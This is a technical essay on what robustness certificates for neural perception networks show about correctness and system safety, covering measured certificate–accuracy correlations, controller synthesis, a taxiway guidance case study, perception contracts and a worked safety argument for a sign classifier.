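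Correct answers aren't guaranteed to receive certificates at a higher rate than wrong ones. A classifier that always answers "stop" receives a certificate for every answer, right or wrong, so the ratio of the two rates is exactly 1 and its certificates are no evidence of correctness. Certificates are also weak evidence for very robust networks. If 90% of a network's wrong answers have certificates, the ratio can't exceed 1/0.9, or about 1.11, even if all its correct answers have them.

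The ratio should be high when most errors come from a slightly misplaced boundary. Suppose a robot should wait whenever another machine will pass within 1.0 metre, but its network has learned a limit of 1.1 metres. The robot waits unnecessarily when the distance is between 1.0 and 1.1 metres, and the network makes no other errors, so no wrong answer can have a certified radius above 0.1 metres. Other errors, such as mistaking a picture of a stop sign on a bus for a real sign, can lie far from any boundary. Labelled examples are needed to find out which kind of error is more common.

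### Measured rates for a robot

In *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (2022), Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues measured these rates for two networks and used them to design controllers. The first network predicts whether a simulated robot travelling between waypoints is on a collision course with another machine, using five numbers that describe the other machine's relative position and motion. Calinescu and colleagues trained the network in the ordinary way, then added a layer that issues Lipschitz certificates for an ℓ2 radius of 0.05 on rescaled inputs.

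The table compares the share of correct answers under the certificates and under a simpler check. The simpler check accepts an answer if the network's confidence is at least 80% after an adjustment that makes confidence match accuracy more closely.

| True situation | All answers | Certified | Not certified | Confident | Not confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a collision course | 91% | 94% | 83% | 93% | 89% |
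| Not on a collision course | 78% | 90% | about 50% | 95% | 50% |

The journal version, *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (2024), gives counts for 49,000 test cases, although its description of the data implies only 4,000. Combining those counts with the rates above gives an accuracy of roughly 90% for certified answers and 53% for uncertified ones. The likelihood ratio is about 2.5, somewhat higher than in the invented table.

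These rates start from the true situation, which the robot doesn't know. It knows only the network's answer and whether that answer has a certificate. In the journal version's model, a quarter of encounters are collision courses. With that proportion, the rates imply roughly these shares of wrong answers:

| Network's answer | Wrong if certified | Wrong if not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Not on a collision course | 2% | 10% |
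| On a collision course | 24% | 65% |

Warnings and all-clears are both more likely to be correct when certified, but about a quarter of certified warnings are still false alarms. An engineer who knew only that 90% of certified answers were correct would trust the warnings too much and the all-clears too little.

### Whether the proof adds anything to confidence

For a network with two classes and a known Lipschitz constant, an answer is certified when the gap between the two scores exceeds a fixed threshold. The confidence check also applies a fixed threshold to this gap, so one of the two checks must accept every input that the other accepts. Calinescu and colleagues report this pattern.

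The evidence of correctness thus comes from the score gap, and an engineer could use the same threshold without proving robustness. When the robot wasn't on a collision course, answers that passed the robustness check but failed the confidence check were right only about 55% of the time, little better than uncertified answers. The proof still guarantees that the answer stays the same within the radius, which a confidence score alone does not.

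With more classes or a different certifier, the two checks can rank answers differently. The second network classifies drivers as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive from eye movements, heart rate and other data collected from people in a driving simulator. Slightly under half of its test inputs received certificates, and certified answers were again more often correct. Neither network processes camera images, so these results are weak evidence about road-sign classifiers.

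### Building the rates into a controller

Calinescu and colleagues use the measured rates in three steps:

1. They split a labelled test set by whether each answer passes the checks, and count how often each true class receives each answer in each group.
2. They put these rates into a Markov chain, a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities. It represents the robot's journey, including its perception errors.
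3. They search for controller settings that meet a requirement, such as a 75% chance of finishing without a collision, and offer the best trade-offs between safety and travel time.

With the robustness check, the robot's controller can use a different probability of waiting in each of four cases, since either of the two answers may come with or without a certificate. For example, it can proceed after a certified all-clear and wait after an uncertified one.

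The checks were compared by how far the resulting trade-offs were from those of a controller with perfect perception. Lower values are better, and the two columns use different scales.

| Check | Robot | Driver monitor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 300 |
| Confidence | 0.14 | 48 |
| Certificate | 0.13 | 78 |
| Both | 0.11 | 41 |

Certificates alone improved both controllers considerably. They did slightly better than confidence for the robot but clearly worse for the driver monitor. Adding the second check helped much less than adding the first.

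The method doesn't require certified answers to be correct more often than uncertified ones. Calinescu and colleagues consider a check that approves wrong answers and rejects correct ones. The measured rates would reveal this, and the controller would rely on the rejected answers instead. A check that approved answers at random would have no effect on the controller. This is a sound way to use a certificate as evidence, because its relation to correctness is measured on labelled data. Elsewhere they say they know accuracy will be higher on approved inputs because they use established verification techniques. No theorem supports that claim, but their measurements on these two networks do.

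They also ran the robot's controllers in the simulator. On longer journeys, the collision rates and travel times came closer to the model's predictions. But the test data came from the same simulator, so this comparison checks the model's calculations, not whether the rates would hold in a real warehouse.

### How far the finding generalises

Mangal and colleagues cite this work, which Mangal co-wrote, to support the broader claim that models trained with robustness in mind tend to be more accurate where they are locally robust. The claim is plausible, but the robot's network isn't an example of such training, because it had ordinary training and received its certifying layer afterwards.

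Leino and Fredrikson's results, discussed earlier for images with several valid labels, also show how often certified answers disagree with the label. On the EuroSAT satellite images, their single-class network was correct and certified on 74.9% of images and had no certificate for 20.4%. The remaining 4.7% had certified answers that disagreed with the label, about 6% of all certified answers. On CIFAR-100, the same calculation gives 7.9% of images, or 22% of certified answers. Some of these answers may be acceptable alternatives to the label, particularly on EuroSAT. Even so, 6% and 22% are too far apart to assume that one dataset's rate applies to another.

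### Robustness and using the right features

Mangal and colleagues argue that conceptual soundness requires robustness where the true class is constant throughout the ball. Their argument implies that a certificate is evidence of conceptual soundness in those cases. If every answer based on appropriate features is robust, a robust answer is more likely than an average answer to be based on such features. The increase is smaller when robustness is more common. Suppose 40% of a network's answers are based on appropriate features. If 80% of all its answers are robust, the share among robust answers is 0.40 / 0.80, or 50%. If 99% are robust, the share is only 40.4%.

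But a robust network can still rely on inappropriate features. Suppose the network that answers "dog" when it detects a tennis ball has certificates for all its "dog" answers. In photographs from a dog park, 95 of every 100 balls might lie beside a dog, so 95% of the certified answers would be correct. In photographs taken by cat owners, the figure might be 10%. The network's certified robustness would be the same in both sets, and its accuracy would differ only because fewer of the cat owners' tennis balls lie beside dogs.

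A high rate of correct certified answers therefore can't show that a network recognises dogs unless the test includes dogs without balls and balls without dogs. Tramèr and colleagues ran a test of this kind with redrawn digits, and their certified classifier failed it.

### Wrong answers with large certificates

Ghiasi and colleagues showed in 2020 that an attacker can also construct inputs that a classifier gets wrong with a large certified radius. The certificates are still valid, because the attacker isn't limited to changes within the certified radius.

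A few such inputs can cancel the evidence that certificates provide in the invented table. If an attacker adds 1,200 pictures with certificates for wrong answers, 7,800 of the 9,200 certified answers are correct, or 84.8%, while the uncertified group is still 85% correct. A certificate is then very slight evidence against an answer, even though attacked pictures make up only 11% of the total. Raising the required radius may not help, because an attacker can aim for a large radius as well as a wrong answer.

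### When to measure the correlation again

A measured likelihood ratio is specific to a network, certifier, radius and distribution of inputs. It is a reasonable guide while all four stay the same and nobody is choosing inputs to exploit it. After retraining, a team should measure it again even if accuracy hasn't changed, because networks that differ only in their random seeds can differ widely in how many images a verifier can certify.

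The share of certified predictions that are wrong also depends on the mix of classes. If collision courses made up half of the robot's encounters instead of a quarter, and the rates within each class stayed the same, about 6% of its certified all-clears would be wrong instead of 2%. An engineer can recalculate this figure for a new mix as long as those rates still hold, but a change in the appearance of the inputs requires new labelled data. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of an outdoor vision system trained in summer and used in snow, and recommend monitoring for such changes.

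*Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) describes a system that responds automatically when its monitor signals a problem. A repair component updates the network, measures its uncertainty again and searches for new controller settings. Measuring after the update makes sense because rates measured on the old network may not apply to the updated one.

The test set must also contain enough errors to estimate the likelihood ratio precisely. In the invented table, 200 of 500 wrong answers had certificates, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.85 to 2.3 for the ratio, treating the rate for correct answers as exact. With only 20 wrong answers, 8 of them certified, the interval would be 1.3 to 4.3. A very accurate classifier therefore needs a larger test set, and a rare class such as stop signs may need a separate test.

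## What certified perception supports in a safety argument

A safety argument sets out why a system is safe enough to use. It breaks that conclusion into smaller claims and lists the evidence and assumptions behind each, so an assessor can check them one by one. Researchers, standards bodies and regulators have proposed robustness certificates as part of the evidence, but their descriptions of what a certificate shows range from "stable" to "safe".

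### "Safe" as another word for unchanged

Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, define "safety for an individual decision in terms of invariance of the classification". Formally, a network is safe for an input x and a region around it if every point in the region gets the same class as x. A network that reads a photograph of an 80 sign as "30" throughout the region is therefore safe by this definition.

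The certificate supports the claim that the output doesn't change. Huang and colleagues only assume truth proximity, by requiring the user to choose a region in which a person would give every point the same class. That is reasonable for pictures, but their method also uses regions in the network's inner layers, where a point is a list of intermediate values. They assume that a person would class all these points alike too, but nobody can look at such a list and tell which sign it represents.

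They don't establish that the network's initial classification is correct. They introduce a function for human perception and mention the traditional measure of correctness, the probability of misclassifying an image, but set that measure aside because they are interested in individual decisions. Their definition of safety compares the network's classifications only with each other.

They justify their focus on the classifier by arguing that a decision is safe as long as the machine learning component behaves correctly. But their proofs don't show that a stable output is correct or that acting on it is safe. Replacing "safe" with "locally robust" throughout would leave the mathematics unchanged. The usage spread, however, and *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) repeats the definition of safety as local robustness.

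### Guidance, standards and law

In *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, guidance hosted by the University of York, Grese and Pasareanu of Carnegie Mellon University write that formal verification can assure engineers that "no adversarial examples exist within a given neighbourhood of an input". This is true if "adversarial example" means any input that changes the prediction. If it means a misclassified input, the claim also requires initial correctness and truth proximity.

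They also describe a way to find larger "safe regions". A program groups labelled data into clusters whose members all share a label. A verifier then finds how far from each cluster's centre the network's output stays the same. The labels provide some evidence for both missing premises, since the network's answer at the centre can be compared with the cluster's label, and the known points nearby share that label. This evidence is weaker for photographs, because the centre of a cluster is the average of its members, and averaging fifty photographs of a sign produces a blurred image that nobody has labelled.

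Another check in the guidance, targeted robustness, is more directly useful for safety. It proves that a particular output never occurs in the ball. Suppose the most dangerous mistake is to read some other sign as "80". If the verifier proves that the classifier never answers "80" in the ball, the car can't make that mistake on any picture in it. This conclusion doesn't depend on initial correctness or truth proximity. An ordinary certificate for "30" also rules out a false "80", but it doesn't rule out a false "30", which could make the car brake sharply on a fast road.

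ISO/IEC (2023) is more careful about whether the initial classification is correct in standard 24029-2, which covers the use of formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. The standard defines stability as the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs change, without reference to the true class. But its example of local robustness begins with an image "correctly classified as a car" and requires the answer "car" for every rotation of up to 5 degrees. The certificate establishes correct answers in this example because the initial classification is correct and a car rotated by up to 5 degrees is clearly still a car. ISO/IEC also warns that such guarantees "do not extend to other samples in the dataset".

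The same standard separates stability from sensitivity, the extent to which the output varies when the inputs change. The 2022 draft explained the difference well: a stable network doesn't respond to noise, and a sensitive one responds to informative changes. These properties are close to the two tracking conditions, adherence and sensitivity. A confusing note in the published edition describes a more sensitive network as "less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative", which contradicts the definition just above it. Anyone who followed the note would credit a classifier for ignoring a repainted sign. A draft of part 3 of the standard again defines stability as invariant output under specified changes, so ISO/IEC have kept the term separate from correctness.

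The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the equipment manufacturer Collins Aerospace examined formal methods in their April 2023 report, *IPC Project ForMuLA*. According to its summary, these methods can help assess a model's "stability, robustness, and compliance with intended behaviours". The project demonstrated them on a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance crews on the ground. This application doesn't involve a camera, and EASA adds that the tools need further development before they can handle models with many inputs. The project is evidence that verifiers can contribute to an aviation safety argument, but it doesn't show, and EASA doesn't claim, that they can establish correct perception.

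The choice of example matters because engineers can say what a bearing estimator should do in terms of measured quantities, but no one can write a similar requirement for a stop sign in terms of 2,700 pixel values. Cordeiro and colleagues call local robustness a geometric property that doesn't depend on what the data mean. They contrast it with domain-specific properties such as those for ACAS Xu, a benchmark based on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Its inputs include the distance and direction of another aircraft, and one of its requirements is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when that aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A network that always answers "clear of conflict" is perfectly robust but fails this requirement.

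Article 15 of the EU AI Act lists accuracy and robustness as separate requirements for high-risk AI systems, so robustness certificates alone are no evidence that a system meets the accuracy requirement. Certified accuracy combines the two, but ordinary accuracy is still worth reporting alongside it, because a certified accuracy of 78% is compatible with an ordinary accuracy of 79% or 99%.

### Certificates as a minimum requirement

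Mangal and colleagues defend certification but do not claim that it is sufficient for safety. They call robustness to small pixel changes "a minimal requirement for safe application of models in security-critical domains".

They argue in part that certificates end what they call a cat-and-mouse game. Testing a classifier with known attacks gives only an upper limit on its robustness, which a better attack may later lower. Unlike testing, a certificate guarantees that no change to the input within the certified radius will alter the classification, so nobody has to repeat the analysis when a new attack appears.

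Attackers can still make changes outside the certified radius. Mangal and colleagues list several physical attacks, including patches that make cars classify stop signs as speed limit signs. They also acknowledge the objection that the usual model of an attacker is too weak, because real attackers needn't keep their changes small, and too strong, because it lets attackers set every pixel individually.

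They reply to the first half that small changes are a starting point for larger ones. An attacker who can make large changes can also make small ones, so a classifier that fails on invisible changes can't withstand a stronger attacker either. They also argue that nobody can formally specify similarity as people see it. If a second network judged which pictures look alike, an attacker could fool both networks at once.

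This is a good argument for systems whose attackers can alter the digital image. It is weaker for a camera wired directly to the car's computer, where an attacker may be unable to change individual pixels. A car could also be safe with a fragile sign classifier if it checks every answer against a map. Since even a perfect classifier isn't robust near a real boundary between classes, the requirement can apply only to pictures that lie well inside a class. With these limits, an assessor can reasonably reject a classifier that fails on most clear photographs after invisible changes, but passing the test is not a reason to approve one.

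Mangal and colleagues consider certification useful mainly when a network is trained for it, because verifying an ordinary network afterwards takes too long and proves too little. A manufacturer that wants to use certificates in its safety argument therefore has to plan for them before training the classifier.

### How perception errors become hazards

Whether a wrong class is dangerous depends on what the vehicle does with it. Car makers assess this with two established procedures, one for accidental failures and one for attacks. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) combines them for perception networks. The procedure for accidental failures, from the standard ISO 26262, rates how badly people could be hurt (severity), how often the car is in a situation where the failure matters (exposure) and whether someone could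 still prevent the accident (controllability). The procedure for attacks, from ISO/SAE 21434, rates how much damage an attack could do and how feasible it is.

Suppose a car's classifier labels an 80 km/h sign as 30. In a traffic jam at 20 km/h, the mistake has no effect. At 80 km/h with a lorry close behind, it could cause a collision if the car brakes hard. The severity and controllability differ between these cases, even though the classifier's output and certificate are the same. Pavlitska and colleagues give crafted inputs the worst controllability rating because a highly automated car has no driver ready to take over. They rate false obstacles one step better because a driver may be able to regain control.

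They consider five limitations of neural networks: poor generalisation, inefficiency, and a lack of explainability, plausibility and robustness. Certificates address part of the lack of robustness, but most of the attacks they list under robustness fall outside a small pixel ball. In one, an attacker places a crafted object in the scene. In another, which they rate as a high risk, a sticker on a vehicle makes the network classify the road as empty. In a third, an attacker adds manipulated pictures to the training data, and a verifier could then issue valid certificates for the wrong answers the network learned from them.

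The timing of errors also matters. Suppose the car photographs each sign five times and accepts a class if the classifier assigns it to at least three of the photographs. The classifier misreads 10% of all photographs, always as the same wrong class.

| How the errors occur | Photographs misread | Signs misread after the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in each photograph | 10% | 0.86% |
| In all five photographs of the same sign | 10% | 10% |

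The stable errors are almost twelve times as likely to survive the vote. They are also harder to notice, because a steady "30" lacks the obvious warning sign of an answer that keeps switching between "80" and "30".

A certificate can guarantee that a classifier will repeat an error. Suppose the car is waiting at a junction, and its next photograph of the sign differs from the current one by at most three steps per pixel. A certificate for the current photograph at ε = 3 then proves that the next one will get the same label, which helps if that label is correct and does harm if it is wrong.

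### An aircraft on a taxiway

A closed-loop analysis follows errors through the whole system, from the vehicle's position to the camera picture, the network's estimate, the steering and the new position. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that guides aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet uses a camera picture to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle of its heading. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and turn no more than 35 degrees away from it.

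The analysis takes four steps:

1. Divide the positions into five classes and the headings into three.
2. Run TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled pictures and count how often each true class leads to each estimate.
3. Build a Markov chain in which these frequencies replace the camera and the network. The chain also contains the controller and a simple model of the aircraft's motion.
4. Use a program called a model checker to calculate the probability of breaking a limit within a given number of steps.

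TaxiNet often makes errors. Of 7,035 pictures with a straight heading, it classified 4,748 (67.5%) correctly and 2,139 (30.4%) as having a left heading.

In the published model, the aircraft starts on the centreline, heading straight. There is a 26.6% chance that wrong estimates make the controller turn it right, mostly because TaxiNet misclassifies the straight heading as leftward. Once the aircraft points right, there is a 3.7% chance that another wrong estimate makes it turn right again and exceed the heading limit. The chance of exceeding the limit on the right within two steering decisions is therefore about 1.0%. Exceeding it on the left is far less likely, because TaxiNet almost always classifies a leftward heading correctly. The controller therefore corrects most of TaxiNet's errors at the next step.

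Păsăreanu and colleagues then added a guard that checks each picture before the system uses it. If the check fails, the camera takes another picture, and after too many failures the system stops. The check passed 82.1% of the pictures. Among these, TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly 76.0% of the time, up from 70.0%, and the position 65.8% of the time, up from 62.4%. With the new frequencies, and excluding runs that stop early, the chance of breaking the heading limit after two decisions falls by more than half, from about 1.0% to 0.4%.

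Mangal and colleagues combine this finding with their claim that networks trained for robustness tend to be more accurate where they are locally robust, and conclude that improving robustness can make the whole system safer. The taxiway study supports the link between accuracy and safety but provides no evidence about robustness, because its guard detects patterns inside the network that tend to accompany large errors instead of checking robustness. Păsăreanu and colleagues write that a robustness check could serve as the guard, but the available ones didn't suit TaxiNet.

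Greater robustness also may not bring greater accuracy. A network may be more accurate on its robust inputs than on its other inputs, but training it to be more robust may lower its overall accuracy, as happened with Dong and colleagues' robot. By this argument, robustness might improve safety, but a team has to measure whether it does for its own network.

The 1.0% also depends on assumptions. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the test pictures are independent samples from a fixed distribution and, for simplicity, that errors in position and heading are independent of each other. Their Markov chain also draws the error at each step independently, although successive pictures on a real taxiway have nearly the same light and markings.

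This last simplification can make a large difference. If TaxiNet repeats its first estimate for the second picture, every mistaken turn leads to another in the same direction, and the probability of breaking the heading limit after two decisions rises from 1.0% to about 39%. This case is extreme because TaxiNet does not respond to the turn at all. The true probability for persistent errors should lie between these two values.

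Darkness lasts for many pictures in a row. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports TaxiNet's results separately for bright and dark conditions. When the aircraft was on the centreline and heading straight, TaxiNet got both position and heading right in 964 bright pictures, and got the position right but gave one particular wrong heading in 44. In the dark, the same counts were 499 and 621, so that wrong answer was more common than the right one. An error rate averaged over both conditions would be too high for daytime and much too low for night.

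Errors that never occurred in the test are a further problem. TaxiNet did not place the aircraft on the right in any of the 398 pictures taken from far left of the centreline. At 95% confidence, it could still make this error in up to 0.75% of such cases. Păsăreanu and colleagues left unobserved errors out when they calculated confidence intervals for the safety of the whole system. They suggest that formal proofs could rule such errors out. That would be a valuable use of a verifier, but the proof would need a formal description of every picture the camera could take from the far left.

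### Perception contracts

Perception contracts turn the problem around by working out which errors the rest of the system can tolerate. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define a contract as a rule M that gives a set of permitted estimates M(x) for each true state x. Let R be a set of safe states. The contract has to meet two conditions:

- **Conformance:** in every state x in R, and in every environment the contract covers, the network's estimate lies in M(x).
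- **Correctness:** for every estimate in M(x), the controller's action takes the vehicle to another state in R.

A vehicle that starts in R then stays in R, because each step leads to another safe state.

For example, a car might have to stay within 1.5 metres of the centre of its lane. At each step, the controller removes half of the estimated offset, and wind may push the car by up to 0.3 metres. If the car starts a step within the limit and the estimate is wrong by at most b metres, the offset after that step is at most 0.75 + 0.5b + 0.3 metres. This is within the limit if b is at most 0.9. The contract can therefore allow errors of up to 0.9 metres, so perception can be far from perfect.

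A network that always reports an offset of zero satisfies every robustness certificate but violates this contract, which compares the estimate with the car's true position. When the car is 1.5 metres from the centre, the estimate is wrong by 1.5 metres, so the controller does nothing and the wind can push the car out of the lane.

On the road, the true state is unknown, so Miao and colleagues use contracts in reverse. They trained a second network on 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states from a driving simulator. Given an estimate, this network returns a set of states the car could be in. The controller then acts as if the car were in the riskiest of them. Miao and colleagues prove that this keeps the car safe under two main conditions. The set must always contain the true state, and an action that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one.

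They tested the method on cars following another vehicle on three tracks, in six kinds of weather and with three steering controllers, 54 combinations in all. When the controllers received the true state, every run was safe. With the ordinary perception networks, only the nine runs in clear weather were safe. In the other 45, the car hit the vehicle in front or left its lane. The correction made 33 of these 45 runs safe, and the results differed sharply between controllers:

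| Steering controller | Unsafe runs without correction | Safe after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified kinematic | 15 | 15 |

All three controllers were tested on the same tracks, in the same weather and with the same perception networks, so whether a corrected run ended safely depended heavily on the controller. The 33 runs that the correction rescued took on average only 2.8% longer than runs with perfect perception. The success rate of 73% doesn't predict results on ordinary roads, because Miao and colleagues chose five kinds of very bad weather.

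The 12 failures don't contradict the proof, because in each one Miao and colleagues found moments when the set of possible states didn't contain the true state. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. If such misses were independent, a run of 100 pictures would have about a one in 10,000 chance of avoiding them all. Yet the car finished many runs safely, so either the misses come in clusters or many of them do no harm.

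A contract makes the safety argument clearer but doesn't complete it. Engineers can prove correctness from the controller and the vehicle's motion, but they have to measure conformance on labelled data, much as they measure a classifier's accuracy. Certificates can help establish conformance. If the estimate for a labelled picture is well within the permitted error, and a proof limits how much small changes to the picture can alter the estimate, the contract also holds for those changes. Certified pose estimation could supply an error bound directly if its assumptions about the object and the camera hold.

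### A worked argument for the sign classifier

The invented sign classifier from the earlier examples was right on 9,500 of 10,000 test photographs, and right and certified on 7,800. Suppose the manufacturer collected these photographs independently from daytime driving and used ε = 3. It also asked an editor to try to change what the sign shows in 50 randomly chosen test photographs, without changing any pixel value by more than three steps. Other people then labelled the results, and no label changed. The manufacturer could offer an assessor this argument:

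| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer stays the same within three steps for 8,000 test photographs | Certificates, with proofs checked by a separate program | The car's computer gives the same answers as the verified network | Rounding errors and image processing before the network |
| The answer is right for 7,800 of them | Human labels | The labels are right | Signs that people find hard to read |
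| Changes of three steps rarely alter what a sign shows | No label changed in 50 edited photographs | No attacker is more skilful than the editor | The true class could still change for up to 5.8% of photographs |
| The classifier keeps a minimum accuracy on new photographs, even after such changes | Certified accuracy of 78% on 10,000 photographs | New photographs come from the same distribution | Night, snow, new signs, stickers and other physical changes |
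| The car responds safely to the answers | None from the certificates | – | Needs a hazard analysis and a closed-loop analysis |

The minimum accuracy in the fourth row follows from the rows above it. Allowing for sampling error reduces the 78% to 76.8%, and allowing for possible failures of truth proximity reduces it by another 5.8 percentage points, to 71%. Each allowance holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence.

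An assessor shouldn't sign a statement that the classifier is "certified safe", because the last row has no evidence. "78% certified accuracy" is true of the test photographs, but it hides the assumptions about new ones. A figure of 71% is also too low for a car that relies on the classifier alone, so the manufacturer would need other safeguards, such as a map of speed limits. The assessor could sign this:

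> Under the assumptions listed in the table, and with 90% confidence, this version of the classifier correctly names the sign in at least 70% of new daytime photographs taken in the tested conditions, even if every pixel value changes by up to three steps. This statement does not cover physical changes to signs or the safety of the car.
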